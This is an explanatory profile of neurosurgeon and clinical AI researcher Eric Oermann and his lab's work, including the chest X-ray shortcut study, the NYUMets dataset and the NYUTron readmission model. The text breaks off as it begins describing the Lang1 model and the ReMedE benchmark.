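# Eric Karl Oermann: neurosurgeon and clinical AI researcher at NYU Langone

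## How did Eric Oermann come to combine neurosurgery with machine learning?

Eric Karl Oermann is a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, and an associate professor of neurosurgery, radiology and data science. They specialise in brain and spine tumours, according to Fordham University's *Eric Oermann*, and run OLAB, an NYU Langone research lab that builds and tests AI for hospitals. In AI, Oermann is known mainly for two of the lab's works: NYUTron (2023), a language model trained on hospital notes, and a 2025 study of how false medical text in training data corrupts such models.

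A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training changes little by little until the outputs fit a set of examples. A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict missing or next words, which researchers can then use for other tasks. Pretraining is the first, general stage of training, on a large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on labelled examples of one task. In a hospital, the text comes from the electronic health record, which holds patients' notes, test results, orders and bills. Data poisoning means planting false or harmful material in the data a model learns from.

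A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or cases that researchers use to score and compare models. Researchers usually score a model that ranks patients by risk with the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. Generalisation is how well a model performs on data from places or times other than those it was trained on. The last-mile problem is that most published medical prediction models do not reach patient care.

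### From mathematics to neurosurgery

Oermann earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Georgetown University in 2007 and an MD there in 2013, according to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Two Georgetown Alumni Among Forbes '30 Under 30' for Health Care* (2015). In mathematics, Oermann focused mainly on differential geometry, which uses calculus to study curves and curved spaces, according to Mount Sinai's *Eric Oermann, MD*. According to the same source, Oermann spent six months before medical school with the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US president, studying human dignity under the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino.

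Pellegrino's influence lasted. Between 2011 and 2014 Oermann published several short commentaries in bioethics journals, including one on lying to patients in order to care for them and one on Hume, death and the role of the physician. NYU OLAB's *Our Work* lists them among the papers on tumours. In his first-person NYU Langone profile, *Eric K. Oermann, MD*, he still credits Pellegrino with teaching him that nothing in medicine matters more than the relationship between physician and patient.

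As a student, Oermann held research fellowships from the Doris Duke foundation and the American Brain Tumor Association. Starting in 2009, Oermann also co-wrote a series of papers on radiosurgery, which treats tumours with tightly focused radiation instead of a scalpel. Oermann was working on the clinical problem before using neural networks, and two regular co-authors on the radiosurgery papers, Brian and Sean Collins, later co-wrote Oermann's first neural network paper as well.

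Oermann did their residency, the specialist training after the MD, in neurosurgery at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. In *Eric Oermann, MD*, an interview with Owkin, a company that works on AI for medicine, Oermann recalled that the department's chair, Joshua Bederson, called software engineering "a super cool outside interest" and promised to help, but admitted having no idea how it would fit with medicine. In January 2015 *Forbes* put Oermann, then a second-year resident, on its "30 Under 30" list for health care, for work on predicting how long individual patients with advanced cancer would live. In Mount Sinai's *Forbes Honors Pioneering Neurosurgery Resident*, Oermann called this "one of the questions that doctors are the worst at answering". Oermann finished the residency in 2020 and was certified by the American Board of Neurological Surgery in 2023, after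 moving to NYU Langone.

### The first neural networks

Accounts of Oermann's turn to machine learning differ. According to Mount Sinai's biography, Oermann first encountered neural networks during the student fellowships. In the NYU Langone profile, Oermann writes that they "developed a major interest" in machine learning for practical medical problems during a later fellowship at Verily, Alphabet's life-science company. In the article about the *Forbes* list, Oermann called a year spent studying machine learning at the University of North Carolina "a pivotal moment".

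Oermann was working on predicting patient survival before his Verily fellowship, which fell within his residency. In *Predicting survival in patients with brain metastases treated with radiosurgery*, published in June 2013, the year of his MD, Oermann, Kress and colleagues tried to forecast who would be alive one year after treatment. (Brain metastases are tumours that have spread to the brain from a cancer elsewhere.) The paper probably grew out of Oermann's year at the University of North Carolina, since his affiliations on it include the university's Lineberger cancer center and his co-authors include Matthew Ewend, a neurosurgeon whom he later named beside Bederson as an early supporter.

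The team had data on 196 patients from more than one institution. They used 98 to train the models and kept two groups of 49 for testing and validation. The inputs included the type of the original cancer and the performance status, a rating of how well someone copes with daily life, and these two mattered most to the networks' predictions. The team compared a single neural network, a group of five networks that voted, and logistic regression, the standard statistical method, which adds up weighted factors and converts the sum into a probability. The five networks together reached an AUC of 84%, against 75% for logistic regression, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.02). They also beat two scoring scales from clinical practice, which 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial neural networks predict survival in brain metastasis patients* (2013) identifies as the Graded Prognostic Assessment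 and the Golden Grading Scale.

With only 49 patients in each held-out group, a handful of cases could change that gap substantially. That same spring, Rodrigues, Bauman and Slotman (2013) studied the same kind of patient in *Classification of Brain Metastases Prognostic Groups Utilizing Artificial Neural Network Approaches*. They tried a range of network designs and found no significant improvement over logistic regression. Oermann's team described its own 2013 result as a promising pilot, and it is better read that way than as proof that networks were the right tool. More recently, Becco Neto, Mota Telles and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence improves survival prediction in patients with brain metastases*, again reported a gain from AI.

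Oermann's next attempt used far more data, and its results were closer to Rodrigues's. Oermann, Rubinsteyn and colleagues (2016), in *Using a Machine Learning Approach to Predict Outcomes after Radiosurgery*, started from 1,810 patients with arteriovenous malformations, tangles of abnormal blood vessels in the brain that can bleed. Their best model, a logistic regression, averaged an AUC of 71%, against 63% for the existing clinical scores. More complex methods did no better. The team suspected that this was partly because of doctors' good judgement. Surgeons keep the dose low near the brainstem, so the data include hardly any cases from which an algorithm could learn the effects of a high dose there. Differences in how centres treated patients also caused problems when the team fitted a model on one centre's patients and tested it on another's, and this difficulty looks more important in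 hindsight. The team judged the predictions not yet good enough to guide the care of individual patients.

### Verily and Project Amber

Oermann had already worked with machine learning before the year at Verily, and the 2013 paper had applied it to a practical question that patients ask. The "major interest" in the NYU Langone profile makes more sense as a change in ambition, from publishing predictors to building tools and getting them used. Oermann's interview with Owkin fits this reading, since what they said about Verily is mostly about a way of working. Oermann said Verily's premise was to hire doctors and software engineers, put them in teams and see what came out, and Oermann tries to run the laboratory at NYU the same way. In the same interview, they called the real-world effect of medical AI so far "fairly marginal" and named the last-mile problem as the one they hoped to see solved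 within ten years.

The fellowship's exact dates are uncertain. Oermann held it during his residency, so no later than 2020, and O'Reilly's *Eric Oermann* (2019), a speaker biography for a conference that April, describes it as complete. The two articles about the *Forbes* listing do not mention it. It seems most likely to have taken place sometime between 2015 and early 2019.

Oermann's second connection with Google was as an adviser on Project Amber, according to NYU OLAB's *Our Team*. The project was based at X, Alphabet's laboratory for experimental projects, then widely known as Google X. X's own account, *Sharing Project Amber with the Mental Health Community*, published in November 2020, does not mention him, and neither X nor the laboratory's biography gives dates or details of his role. The Amber team wanted an objective measure of depression, comparable to blood glucose for diabetes,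 and looked for one in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. They built a cap with three dry sensors that took about three minutes to set up. With a group at Florida State University, they confirmed an earlier finding that the brain's response to winning a game is weaker in people with depression. But three years of work produced no single biomarker for depression, and the team came to think it unlikely that one exists. *The Amber Collection*, also from X, recounts that the project closed in 2020 and the team released its hardware designs and software for anyone to use. Katherine Link, who worked on Amber as a Google AI resident, later joined Oermann's laboratory.

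### AISINAI and the head scans

At Mount Sinai, Oermann directed a research group called AISINAI, which Mount Sinai (2018) described as scientists, physicians and researchers developing AI to improve care and diagnosis. The group grew out of one project. In about 2015, Oermann and Joseph Titano, of the radiology department, decided to try deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, on head scans. They had tens of thousands of scans, but nobody had labeled the images to show what was wrong. The group used automatic language processing to extract labels from the radiologists' written reports, and published the method in the journal *Radiology* early in 2018. Training on noisy labels like these is called weakly supervised learning. Oermann told the reporter Erik Ridley, for *AI algorithm can triage head CT exams for urgent review*, that labeling so many images by hand would have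 been prohibitively slow.

Titano, Oermann and colleagues published the result in *Nature Medicine* that August as *Automated deep-neural-network surveillance of cranial images for acute neurologic events* (2018). They trained a network on 37,236 head CT scans to flag those with critical findings, such as stroke or bleeding, so that radiologists could read these first. They then ran a randomised, double-blind trial in a simulated clinic. The network took 1.2 seconds per scan on average, while the radiologists took 177 seconds to read one and raise an alarm. The network was less accurate than the radiologists. It could have alerted doctors to half of the critical cases, with a false alarm rate of 21% in Ridley's report and 25% in NeurologyLive's *Broad Range of Acute Neurological Illnesses Identified by AI Platform*. It moved urgent scans up the queue (P = 0.01), which matters more than its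 speed, since a scan can wait minutes or hours before anyone opens it. Mount Sinai had not yet used the network on patients, and all the data came from a single hospital system.

### The pneumonia detector

The group's next paper, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), with Oermann as last author, examined whether a network trained in one hospital would work in another. The group collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They took a standard image network, pretrained on everyday photographs, and fine-tuned it to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both. They used the Indiana X-rays only for outside testing. The table gives the AUC for each combination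 of training and test data, always on patients whose images were not used in training.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 75.0% | 69.5% | 77.3% | 72.5% |
| Mount Sinai | 71.7% | 80.2% | 86.2% | 75.6% |
| Both | 73.3% | 80.5% | 93.1% | 81.5% |

Each single-hospital network did worse at the other large hospital than at its own. The network trained on both sets (bottom row) scored 93.1% on the pooled test images, but the improvement appeared only when the test mixed the two hospitals. On either hospital's images alone, it was no better than a network trained only there.

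The explanation is that pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH's (1.2%) or Indiana's (1.0%). Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were taken with portable machines at the bedsides of patients too unstable to be moved to the radiology department, and the labelling software counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. The hospital an image came from was therefore a strong clue to whether it would be labelled as pneumonia.

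A program that ignores the lungs and only recognizes which hospital an X-ray came from can still reach an AUC of about 76%. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, with 99 cases of pneumonia at the first and 1 at the second. The program gives every image from the first hospital a high score and every image from the second a low one. The AUC is the chance that a random image with pneumonia scores higher than a random image without it, counting ties as half. The image with pneumonia comes from the first hospital 99% of the time, and the image without it comes from the second 999 times in 1,900, or about 52.6% of the time. The program therefore ranks the pair correctly in 0.99 × 52.6%, or 52.1%, of draws. In almost all the others, the two images come from the same hospital and tie, which adds another 23.7 points. At a third hospital, where every image gets the same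 score, the AUC drops to 50%.

On the real pooled test images, sorting by hospital alone gave Zech and colleagues an AUC of 86.1%.

A network can take this shortcut only if it can identify the hospital from the image. The team trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, which differed between hospitals. Most other parts of the image also contained clues. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. The team suspected that this was due to subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

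To check that the networks used the shortcut, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each large hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 73.9% on the pooled test and 73.2% in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, as in the example above, the pooled score rose to 89.9% and the Indiana score fell to 64.1%. This experiment is the most convincing part of the paper because the total numbers of images and pneumonia cases stayed fixed.

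The Indiana results are the weakest evidence. Only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, so the margins of error are wide, and in two of the paper's five main comparisons, both involving Indiana, the team found no significant drop in performance outside the training hospital. The network trained on both hospitals also had the highest Indiana score of the three in the table, so pooling the data did no visible harm there. The problem was that its 93% score on the pooled test overstated how well it would do at the new hospital, where it scored 82%.

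The problem can also arise within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different makers, and one set of images was archived with its colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked at the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%, so a model could still use where an X-ray was taken as a shortcut to predicting the disease. Zech and colleagues advised testing such systems at a variety of outside hospitals before anyone relied on them.

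The scores date from 2018, when researchers usually shrank X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels before giving them to a network. Later models still have the same difficulty. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays from one institution. Its AUC fell from 76% to 67% on a second set from the same institution, collected over a period that ran almost a year longer.

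## What does Oermann lead at NYU Langone, and who are the main collaborators?

Oermann moved to NYU Langone after finishing the residency in 2020, probably within a year or so. An undated NYU Langone article about the recruitment already describes their research on COVID-19, and the laboratory had a full roster of students by the 2022–23 academic year. The article lists Oermann as an assistant professor of neurosurgery and radiology. The 2022–23 team page of NYU OLAB adds data science, the third of their present fields. Oermann was still an assistant professor in 2023 but was an associate professor by 2026, when Fordham University introduced them as a speaker.

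Oermann is also associate program director of the neurosurgery residency, according to NYU Langone's *Department of Neurosurgery Faculty*. The program director is Daniel Orringer, one of Oermann's closest research partners. In an older version of the faculty list, other surgeons hold both posts. The newer version still lists Oermann as an assistant professor, so either the residency post came before the promotion or NYU Langone hasn't updated the title.

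Oermann still practises surgery alongside the research. In November 2026 NYU Langone was offering appointments with them for brain, spine and epilepsy surgery. Oermann's procedures include radiosurgery, the subject of their first papers, and laser interstitial thermal therapy, in which a surgeon inserts a thin laser fibre into the brain and uses heat to destroy diseased tissue.

### How OLAB works

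OLAB is in the medical center, while NYU's Center for Data Science is downtown. In the Owkin interview, Oermann said this location "really captures the mission of the lab", which is to find out how AI can change patient care. He seats physicians with computer scientists, as Verily did, and said people from about ten departments work on the lab's projects.

John Golfinos, the chairman of neurosurgery, bought a computer named BigO, which started the NYU Medical Foundation Model Program. A foundation model is a large model that researchers pretrain once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Such models need a lot of specialised hardware, most of which Oermann credits to the dean of the medical school. The program's team has included doctors, computer scientists and a research nurse.

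OLAB says its members study AI "to save human intelligence and understand consciousness". According to Oermann's hospital profile, the nature of AI and the nature of human intelligence are "fundamentally the same question", and trying to build a general AI will reveal how human intelligence works. Few of the laboratory's recent papers test that idea, and most are about clinical prediction, surgery and medical language models.

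Students do much of the laboratory's work. In 2022–23 it had one postdoctoral fellow, two graduate students, four medical students from three different schools, a neurosurgery resident and six undergraduates. Two of the undergraduates were first and second authors on a 2022 preprint about predicting which patients would return to hospital. Former members include John Zech, who led the pneumonia study and went into radiology at Columbia University, and others who left for Nvidia, ByteDance and the medical data company Tempus.

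Oermann also co-founded the Medical AI Research Collaboration Hub (MARCH), a year-long programme for students, doctors and scientists. It seems to date from Oermann's years at Mount Sinai. According to MARCH, Mount Sinai's medical school and National Taiwan University organised the programme, and Oermann's old group AISINAI was among the centres behind it. Participants attended workshops on the technical foundations of medical AI, formed teams and developed a project with mentors from both institutions and elsewhere. All participants could attend the workshops in Taiwan, and selected teams went on to a hackathon in New York.

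### The main collaborators

Kyunghyun Cho, a professor of computer science and data science at NYU, is Oermann's main collaborator on language models. Cho was a postdoctoral fellow with the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and has also held a senior research post at the biotechnology company Genentech. Some of Cho and Oermann's joint work is not medical, such as a 2025 preprint with Marinescu on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

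Yindalon Aphinyanaphongs, a physician with a doctorate, directs NYU Langone's Predictive Analytics Unit. The Foundation Model Program describes his job as turning "medical AI ideas into medical AI tools". This is the last-mile problem, and a laboratory that wants its models used needs someone inside the hospital whose job is to deploy them.

Three younger researchers have led much of the laboratory's best-known work. Lavender Jiang, who studied engineering and mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University before starting a PhD with the group, was the lead researcher and principal engineer of NYUTron. Daniel Alber was first author of the 2025 data-poisoning study. Anton Alyakin was first author of the papers on turning neurosurgical journals into training data.

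Orringer contributes an imaging method they helped invent, stimulated Raman histology. It uses lasers to image fresh tumour tissue during an operation, without the slicing and staining that a pathologist's slide usually needs. Oermann and Orringer planned an algorithm that would predict a tumour's mutations from these images. Many mutations change how cells look, so a trained neural network might recognise them while the patient is still in surgery, long before a genetic test could come back. Knowing the type of tumour could then help the surgeon decide how much tissue to remove.

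That was the plan when Oermann was recruited, and the hospital's article gives no accuracy figures for it. Later publications on NYU OLAB's list address related problems. Nasir-Moin, Wadiura and colleagues (2024) paired the laser images with fluorescence microscopy to locate protoporphyrin IX, a substance that makes some brain tumours glow under blue light. Alber and colleagues used deep learning on the same kind of image to estimate how many macrophages, a type of immune cell, had moved into a tumour.

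### NYUMets

Douglas Kondziolka, the department's vice chair for clinical research, contributed a decade of well-kept patient records. He came to NYU Langone to head its Center for Advanced Radiosurgery and soon began cataloguing patients' brain scans, treatments and outcomes. According to NYU Langone, Oermann saw that other researchers could use the registry if the team removed the patients' identities and linked it to NYU's other data. The result is NYUMets, an open dataset on brain metastases, which Nvidia and Amazon Web Services also supported.

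The first release holds more than 20,000 image sequences from 8,003 MRI studies of 1,429 patients, according to the NYU Data Catalog's *NYUMets*. It also has 2,367 expert outlines of tumours, clinical follow-up at 4,860 points in time and 81,562 medication updates. The average patient contributed six imaging studies over 17 months, and these repeat scans make the dataset unusual. Kondziolka complained that doctors can see that a tumour has shrunk but don't know whether it shrank by 17% or 75%, or which treatment shrank it. To find out, a researcher needs the same patient's scans in order, with records of the drugs and radiation given between them. Oermann wants computer scientists to treat cancer as "a disease someone lives with over time". The series are probably incomplete for many patients, since the hospital says patients average nine scans over roughly two years of treatment.

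Link, Schnurman and colleagues published the dataset in *Nature Communications* in 2024, along with neural networks designed for series of scans. The main result is an algorithm for detecting small tumours, which NYU Langone calls state of the art. Earlier scans should help, because a faint spot that has grown since the last visit is more suspicious than one seen only once. But all the patients came from one centre's registry, so the pneumonia study's advice about outside testing applies here too.

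Researchers can use the data free of charge for non-commercial purposes if they apply, sign a sharing agreement and have an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. AWS's *NYUMets Brain Dataset* lists more than 2,000 patients, but the catalogue's figure of 1,429 is safer because it matches the hospital's own articles. The hospital also called NYUMets the world's largest public database of brain tumour images, but that claim is now out of date, at least for MRI studies of metastases. *An 11,000-Study Open-Access Dataset of Longitudinal Magnetic Resonance Images of Brain Metastases* (2025) describes 11,884 studies from 1,430 patients, almost 50% more studies than NYUMets has. It gives NYUMets users a second large collection to test on.

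### Journals, brains and other hospitals' data

Alyakin, Kurland and colleagues trained CNS-CLIP on neurosurgical literature and published it in the journal *Neurosurgery* in 2025. CLIP is a method for training a network on pictures paired with text. The network learns to turn each picture and caption into a list of numbers, so that matching pairs have similar lists and mismatched pairs have different ones. It can then find the picture that best fits a description, or the reverse. Medical journals suit this method because every figure already has a caption. Oermann's group had also reused existing text at Mount Sinai, where it took labels for head scans from radiologists' reports. A second 2025 paper led by Alyakin, *Repurposing the scientific literature with vision-language models*, continues this work.

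The neuroscience projects are closer to the laboratory's more ambitious aims. Hachisuka, Shor and colleagues (2025) studied one-shot perceptual learning in humans. For example, a degraded picture can look like meaningless blotches until the viewer sees the clear original, after which it is easy to recognise. Neural networks usually need many examples to learn something new, and Oermann lists learning from few examples as a main research interest.

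Another project, with the Center for Data Science, aims to decode signals from the human brain, starting with computer chips. The team is developing tools to work out from the outside how a microprocessor functions, and hopes to apply them to circuits of nerve cells. Engineers know exactly how a chip works, so researchers can check the tools' results, which they cannot do with a brain. It is not yet known whether the tools will work on nerve cells, but Oermann said they "may one day be helpful".

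Several other papers address the weakness the pneumonia study exposed. Puli, Zhang, Oermann and Ranganath (2021) worked on prediction when the training data offer a misleading shortcut, as the X-rays did. Valliani, Gulamali and colleagues (2022) tried to adapt imaging networks to scans from unfamiliar sources. Cheung and colleagues (2023) used federated learning to detect bleeding in the brain. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients and shares only the model's updates, so the model can learn from many hospitals without the scans leaving them.

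Some of the laboratory's tools are much simpler, such as the automatic registry of spine operations that Cheung and colleagues built. It uses search patterns that surgeons wrote by hand to find the relevant phrases in hospital text. Surgeons can read these patterns and see why the program sorted an operation as it did, which is hard to do with a neural network.

### The papers with Kang Zhang

Three of the newest papers on Oermann's hospital profile come from a large international group around Kang Zhang, an ophthalmologist and AI researcher. One appeared in *Cell* in September 2026 and the others in *Nature Medicine* in September and October. The collaboration dates back to at least 2024, when Oermann co-authored Zhang and colleagues' review of digital twins, computer models of individual patients that researchers can use to try out treatments.

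These three papers should not be treated as OLAB's work. The *Cell* paper has more than 40 authors, and the September *Nature Medicine* paper has 46. Oermann is next to last on the *Cell* paper, before Zhang, a position biomedical journals usually keep for senior contributors. Readers cannot tell from an author list who designed a study, supplied data or gave advice, so the three papers are poor evidence of what Oermann's own laboratory can do.

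### Companies, patents and publication counts

Oermann has founded or co-founded three medical AI startups, according to the laboratory's older team page, and sits on the clinical advisory boards of several technology companies, according to the hospital profile. Neither page names the companies. In the Owkin interview, Oermann recalled one startup from their Mount Sinai years, whose team built its own machines and began prototyping on them inside the hospital. The laboratory's list also includes three US patent applications from 2024. Oermann filed two of them alone, both on AI models, and filed the third, on a way of generating stereoscopic images, with Kondziolka and two former students. These commercial ties do not discredit the research, but they are a reason to check a paper's competing-interest statement when judging it.

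In November 2026, the hospital profile listed 167 publications for Oermann and the laboratory's website listed 298. The smaller figure is a much better estimate of his distinct papers. The website's total comes from a list that mixes journal articles with preprints, conference abstracts and patent applications, and often includes the same work more than once. NYUMets appears as a 2023 preprint, a 2023 conference abstract and the 2024 article. A 2021 review of bleeding from brain aneurysms appears three times with slightly different citations, and one 2024 entry is a garbled copy of another, with "Open Library of Bioscience" in place of the title. The list also stops at 2025, so it omits the three 2026 papers with Zhang that the hospital's count includes.

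## What have the laboratory's hospital language models achieved?

Most medical prediction models never reach patient care, a failure known as the last-mile problem. Oermann blames much of it on the way the models take in data. A conventional model needs its inputs arranged in columns, such as age, heart rate and number of recent emergency visits. Somebody has to find each item in the electronic health record, clean it and keep supplying it once the model is running. In a 2023 Q&A with Healthcare Innovation, Oermann said that a request for a new model "frequently sets off a multi-month process" of searching for such inputs.

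Oermann proposes letting the model read the notes that doctors already write. These notes record what the clinician thought important at every patient encounter, so they could serve as the input for almost any prediction. For example, nursing leaders at NYU Langone wanted to predict how well nourished patients were. Oermann told Healthcare Innovation that they "wouldn't even know where to start" with a conventional model, but that the notes already contain clues.

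This would make models quicker to build and install, but that is only part of the last-mile problem. Even a model that is easy to install does nothing for a hospital if the staff have no useful way to act on its predictions.

### How NYUTron works

In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (2023), Jiang, Liu and colleagues put the idea into practice in four steps. They first collected 7.25 million notes on 387,144 patients from four NYU Langone hospitals. The notes were written between January 2011 and May 2020 and contain about 4.1 billion words.

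They then pretrained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers, using a design called BERT. The software hid 15% of the words or word fragments in the notes, and the network learned to fill them in, so nobody had to label the notes. To complete "started on antibiotics for ___", for example, the network has to learn which conditions doctors treat with antibiotics. Pretraining took three weeks on 24 Nvidia A100 chips.

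For fine-tuning, the team replaced the part of the network that predicts words with one that estimates the probability of an outcome. They trained a separate copy for each of five tasks. For readmission, they used discharge notes, each labeled with whether the patient was back in hospital within 30 days. A run took six hours on eight chips.

The last step was to connect the model to the live record system. When a doctor signs a discharge note, the system sends the note to a server named NYUTriton, which runs the model. A second server then stores the prediction and generates an email to the doctor.

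Four Nvidia employees co-wrote the paper: Nima Pour Nejatian, Anas Abidin, Mona Flores and Anthony Costa. Abidin helped Oermann and NYU Langone's Duo Wang build the live system, and NYUTriton is a modified version of Nvidia's server software. Nvidia sells the chips that hospitals would need to train such models, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Oermann declared consulting work for Google and the investment firm Sofinnova, and a stake in Artisight, which makes software for running hospitals.

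### Scores on the five tasks

The team compared NYUTron with conventional models that used decision trees and the inputs of established scoring systems. The AUCs below are medians of five training runs, and the gains appear to be in percentage points.

| Task | When the model predicts | NYUTron's AUC | Gain over the conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | At discharge | 79.9% | 5.4 |
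| Death in hospital | At admission | 94.9% | 7.4 |
| Burden of chronic disease, in bands | At admission | 89.4% | No comparison |
| Length of stay, in four ranges | At admission | 78.7% | 12.3 |
| Insurer's initial refusal to pay | At admission | 87.2% | 14.7 |

Some of NYUTron's gains over the conventional models are probably overstated, because those models lacked inputs that the team could not easily extract. The model for predicting death in hospital lacked the Glasgow Coma Scale (a standard rating of consciousness), urine output and whether the patient was on a ventilator. The model for predicting length of stay lacked the diagnosis. Oermann could fairly reply that conventional models have this same problem in a working hospital, but the comparison then measures how easy the inputs are to obtain as well as how well each model predicts.

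NYU Langone Health's publicity article *NYUTron Designed to Smooth Hospital Operations for Better Patient Care* misstated the length-of-stay score, saying that the program "estimated 79 percent of patients' actual length of stay". The 78.7% is an AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, not the percentage of patients it was right about.

All the scores in the table come from tests on notes written after the training notes, which lowered the scores. For readmission, Jiang and colleagues trained their model on notes up to May 2021. It reached an AUC of 84.1% on other notes from the same period, but 80.2% on notes from June to December 2021. Notes from the same months tend to share doctors, treatments and writing habits, so they make an easier test. A model in use always has to read notes written after its training. The 2018 X-ray study found the same weakness between hospitals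 rather than over time. The language models' scores fell more on later notes than the conventional model's did.

The team also tested how much pretraining on the hospital's own notes had helped. They fine-tuned several other language models on the same 392,336 labelled readmission examples. Models pretrained on books, Wikipedia or biomedical papers scored 2.4 to 3.2 points lower than NYUTron. But a model pretrained partly on notes from the University of Florida's hospitals scored 80.1%, as high as NYUTron. Pretraining on NYU's own notes helped when there were few labelled examples, but the advantage disappeared as the number of examples grew. Jiang and colleagues therefore advised hospitals without much computing power to fine-tune a model pretrained elsewhere on their own data.

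Performance fell when the team moved models between NYU Langone's Manhattan and Brooklyn hospitals. Local fine-tuning helped here too, and Oermann told Healthcare Innovation that extra training at the new site could "salvage it to a certain extent". On intensive-care notes from a Boston hospital, NYUTron reached an AUC of only 67% after fine-tuning on about 42,000 of them. That was 3.8 points higher than a similar model whose pretraining had included notes from the same Boston database.

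### Against six physicians

Jiang and colleagues asked six doctors to predict from 20 discharge notes whether each patient would return to the hospital within 30 days. The doctors were three senior neurosurgeons, two neurosurgery residents and an intensive-care resident. Eleven of the patients had returned. NYUTron identified nine of them, while the median doctor identified half. Both wrongly predicted a return for one of the other nine patients. Oermann recalled in the interview that one "very, very senior physician" beat the model.

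Twenty cases are too few to rank a model against doctors, since the gap between them was three or four patients. The sample also favoured the model. The notes came from the easier test set, which was from the same period as the training data, and more than half of the patients returned, compared with about one in nine normally. A doctor who relied on the usual rate would therefore have answered "no" too often.

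### The live trial

From January to April 2022, the team ran NYUTron on discharge notes as doctors signed them. There were 29,286 discharges, and 3,271 patients returned within 30 days. The model had flagged 2,692 of them, or 82.3%. Its precision, the share of flagged patients who returned, was 20.58%, which implies that it flagged about 13,100 patients in total.

| | Returned | Did not return | Total |
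|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,692 | about 10,400 | about 13,100 |
| Not flagged | 579 | about 15,600 | about 16,200 |
| Total | 3,271 | 26,015 | 29,286 |

The model flagged 45% of patients who went home, or about 109 a day, of whom about 22 would return. The team had set the threshold low, at a predicted risk of 7%, to catch at least 80% of readmissions, and accepted many false alarms as a result. Flagged patients were still nearly six times as likely to return as unflagged ones (20.6% against 3.6%). Whether that is good enough depends on what the hospital does for flagged patients. A hospital could perhaps make 109 extra phone calls a day, but it could not delay 109 discharges a day.

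The AUC during the trial was 78.7%, close to the 79.9% from an earlier test on notes written after the training notes. This is good evidence that the model worked about as well in live use as the team had expected.

Predicting a readmission helps a patient only if someone could prevent it. Physicians reviewed 100 readmissions that the model had correctly predicted and judged 27 preventable at the time of discharge. If that share held for all the readmissions it correctly predicted, about one in 18 flagged patients would have a preventable readmission, but it may well not hold. The paper's main text describes the 100 cases as a random sample, but according to its methods section, the team took 20 from each of five departments, half with the highest predicted risks and half with the lowest.

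Less encouragingly, the review also found that the model predicted higher risk for patients whom the hospital already expected back. Of the 100 readmissions, 39 were planned, and the model's average predicted risk was 82% for these, compared with 32% for the unplanned ones.

Performance also varied between groups of patients in the earlier test. The AUC was highest for patients aged 10 to 40, fell with each decade after that and was lowest for patients in their eighties, the largest age group. The team suspected that this was because older patients had more complicated illnesses. Among the five largest racial groups, the model did best on Chinese patients and worst on Black patients, a difference the team called mild. The gap between departments was much larger, with an AUC of 90% in neurology and 68% in internal medicine outside cancer care.

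The trial did not change patients' care. It had no comparison group and prescribed no action for flagged patients, so it could not show whether NYUTron prevents readmissions. Jiang and colleagues wrote that the "ultimate validation" must come from randomised controlled trials. They suggested follow-up calls for low-risk patients and extra care not to discharge high-risk patients too early, and warned that staff might come to rely too much on the predictions.

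### What came after the trial

In June 2023 NYU Langone Health said its hospitals were using NYUTron to predict readmissions. Nvidia reported that the model had been used for more than 50,000 discharges and that doctors received its predictions by email. Oermann's team was planning a clinical trial of interventions based on those predictions and told Healthcare Innovation that over 100 further tasks were in development.

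No results from such a trial seem to have appeared. When members of the same team described NYUTron's record in March 2026, they cited the 2022 deployment and the comparisons with conventional models, but no randomised trial. The public statements that the hospitals use NYUTron date from around the time of its publication, and it is unclear whether the hospitals still use it. NYUTron got closer to routine clinical use than most medical prediction models, since it ran on live notes across a large hospital system, but its benefit to patients remains unproven.

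### Lang1 and the ReMedE test

By 2025, hospitals could buy access to much larger general models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The laboratory's next model, Lang1, was partly a test of whether it was still worthwhile for hospitals to train their own. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Lang1 in November 2025, and Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) revised the results in March 2026.

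Lang1 comes in three sizes, with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion adjustable numbers. The team pretrained it on 80 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of clinical text and 627 billion from the internet, drawing equally on the two. The clinical text came from 180 million notes on 11.7 million patients and had 14.5 times as many words as NYUTron's clinical text. Lang1 predicts the next word, as chatbots do, whereas NYUTron fills in missing words. Lang1 can therefore answer multiple-choice questions about a note, and one model can handle every task.

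The team built a benchmark called ReMedE from 668,331 hospital notes to compare models. It covers the same five tasks as NYUTron, and its test notes date from 2024, later than all the pretraining data. These are the average AUCs in the 2026 version.

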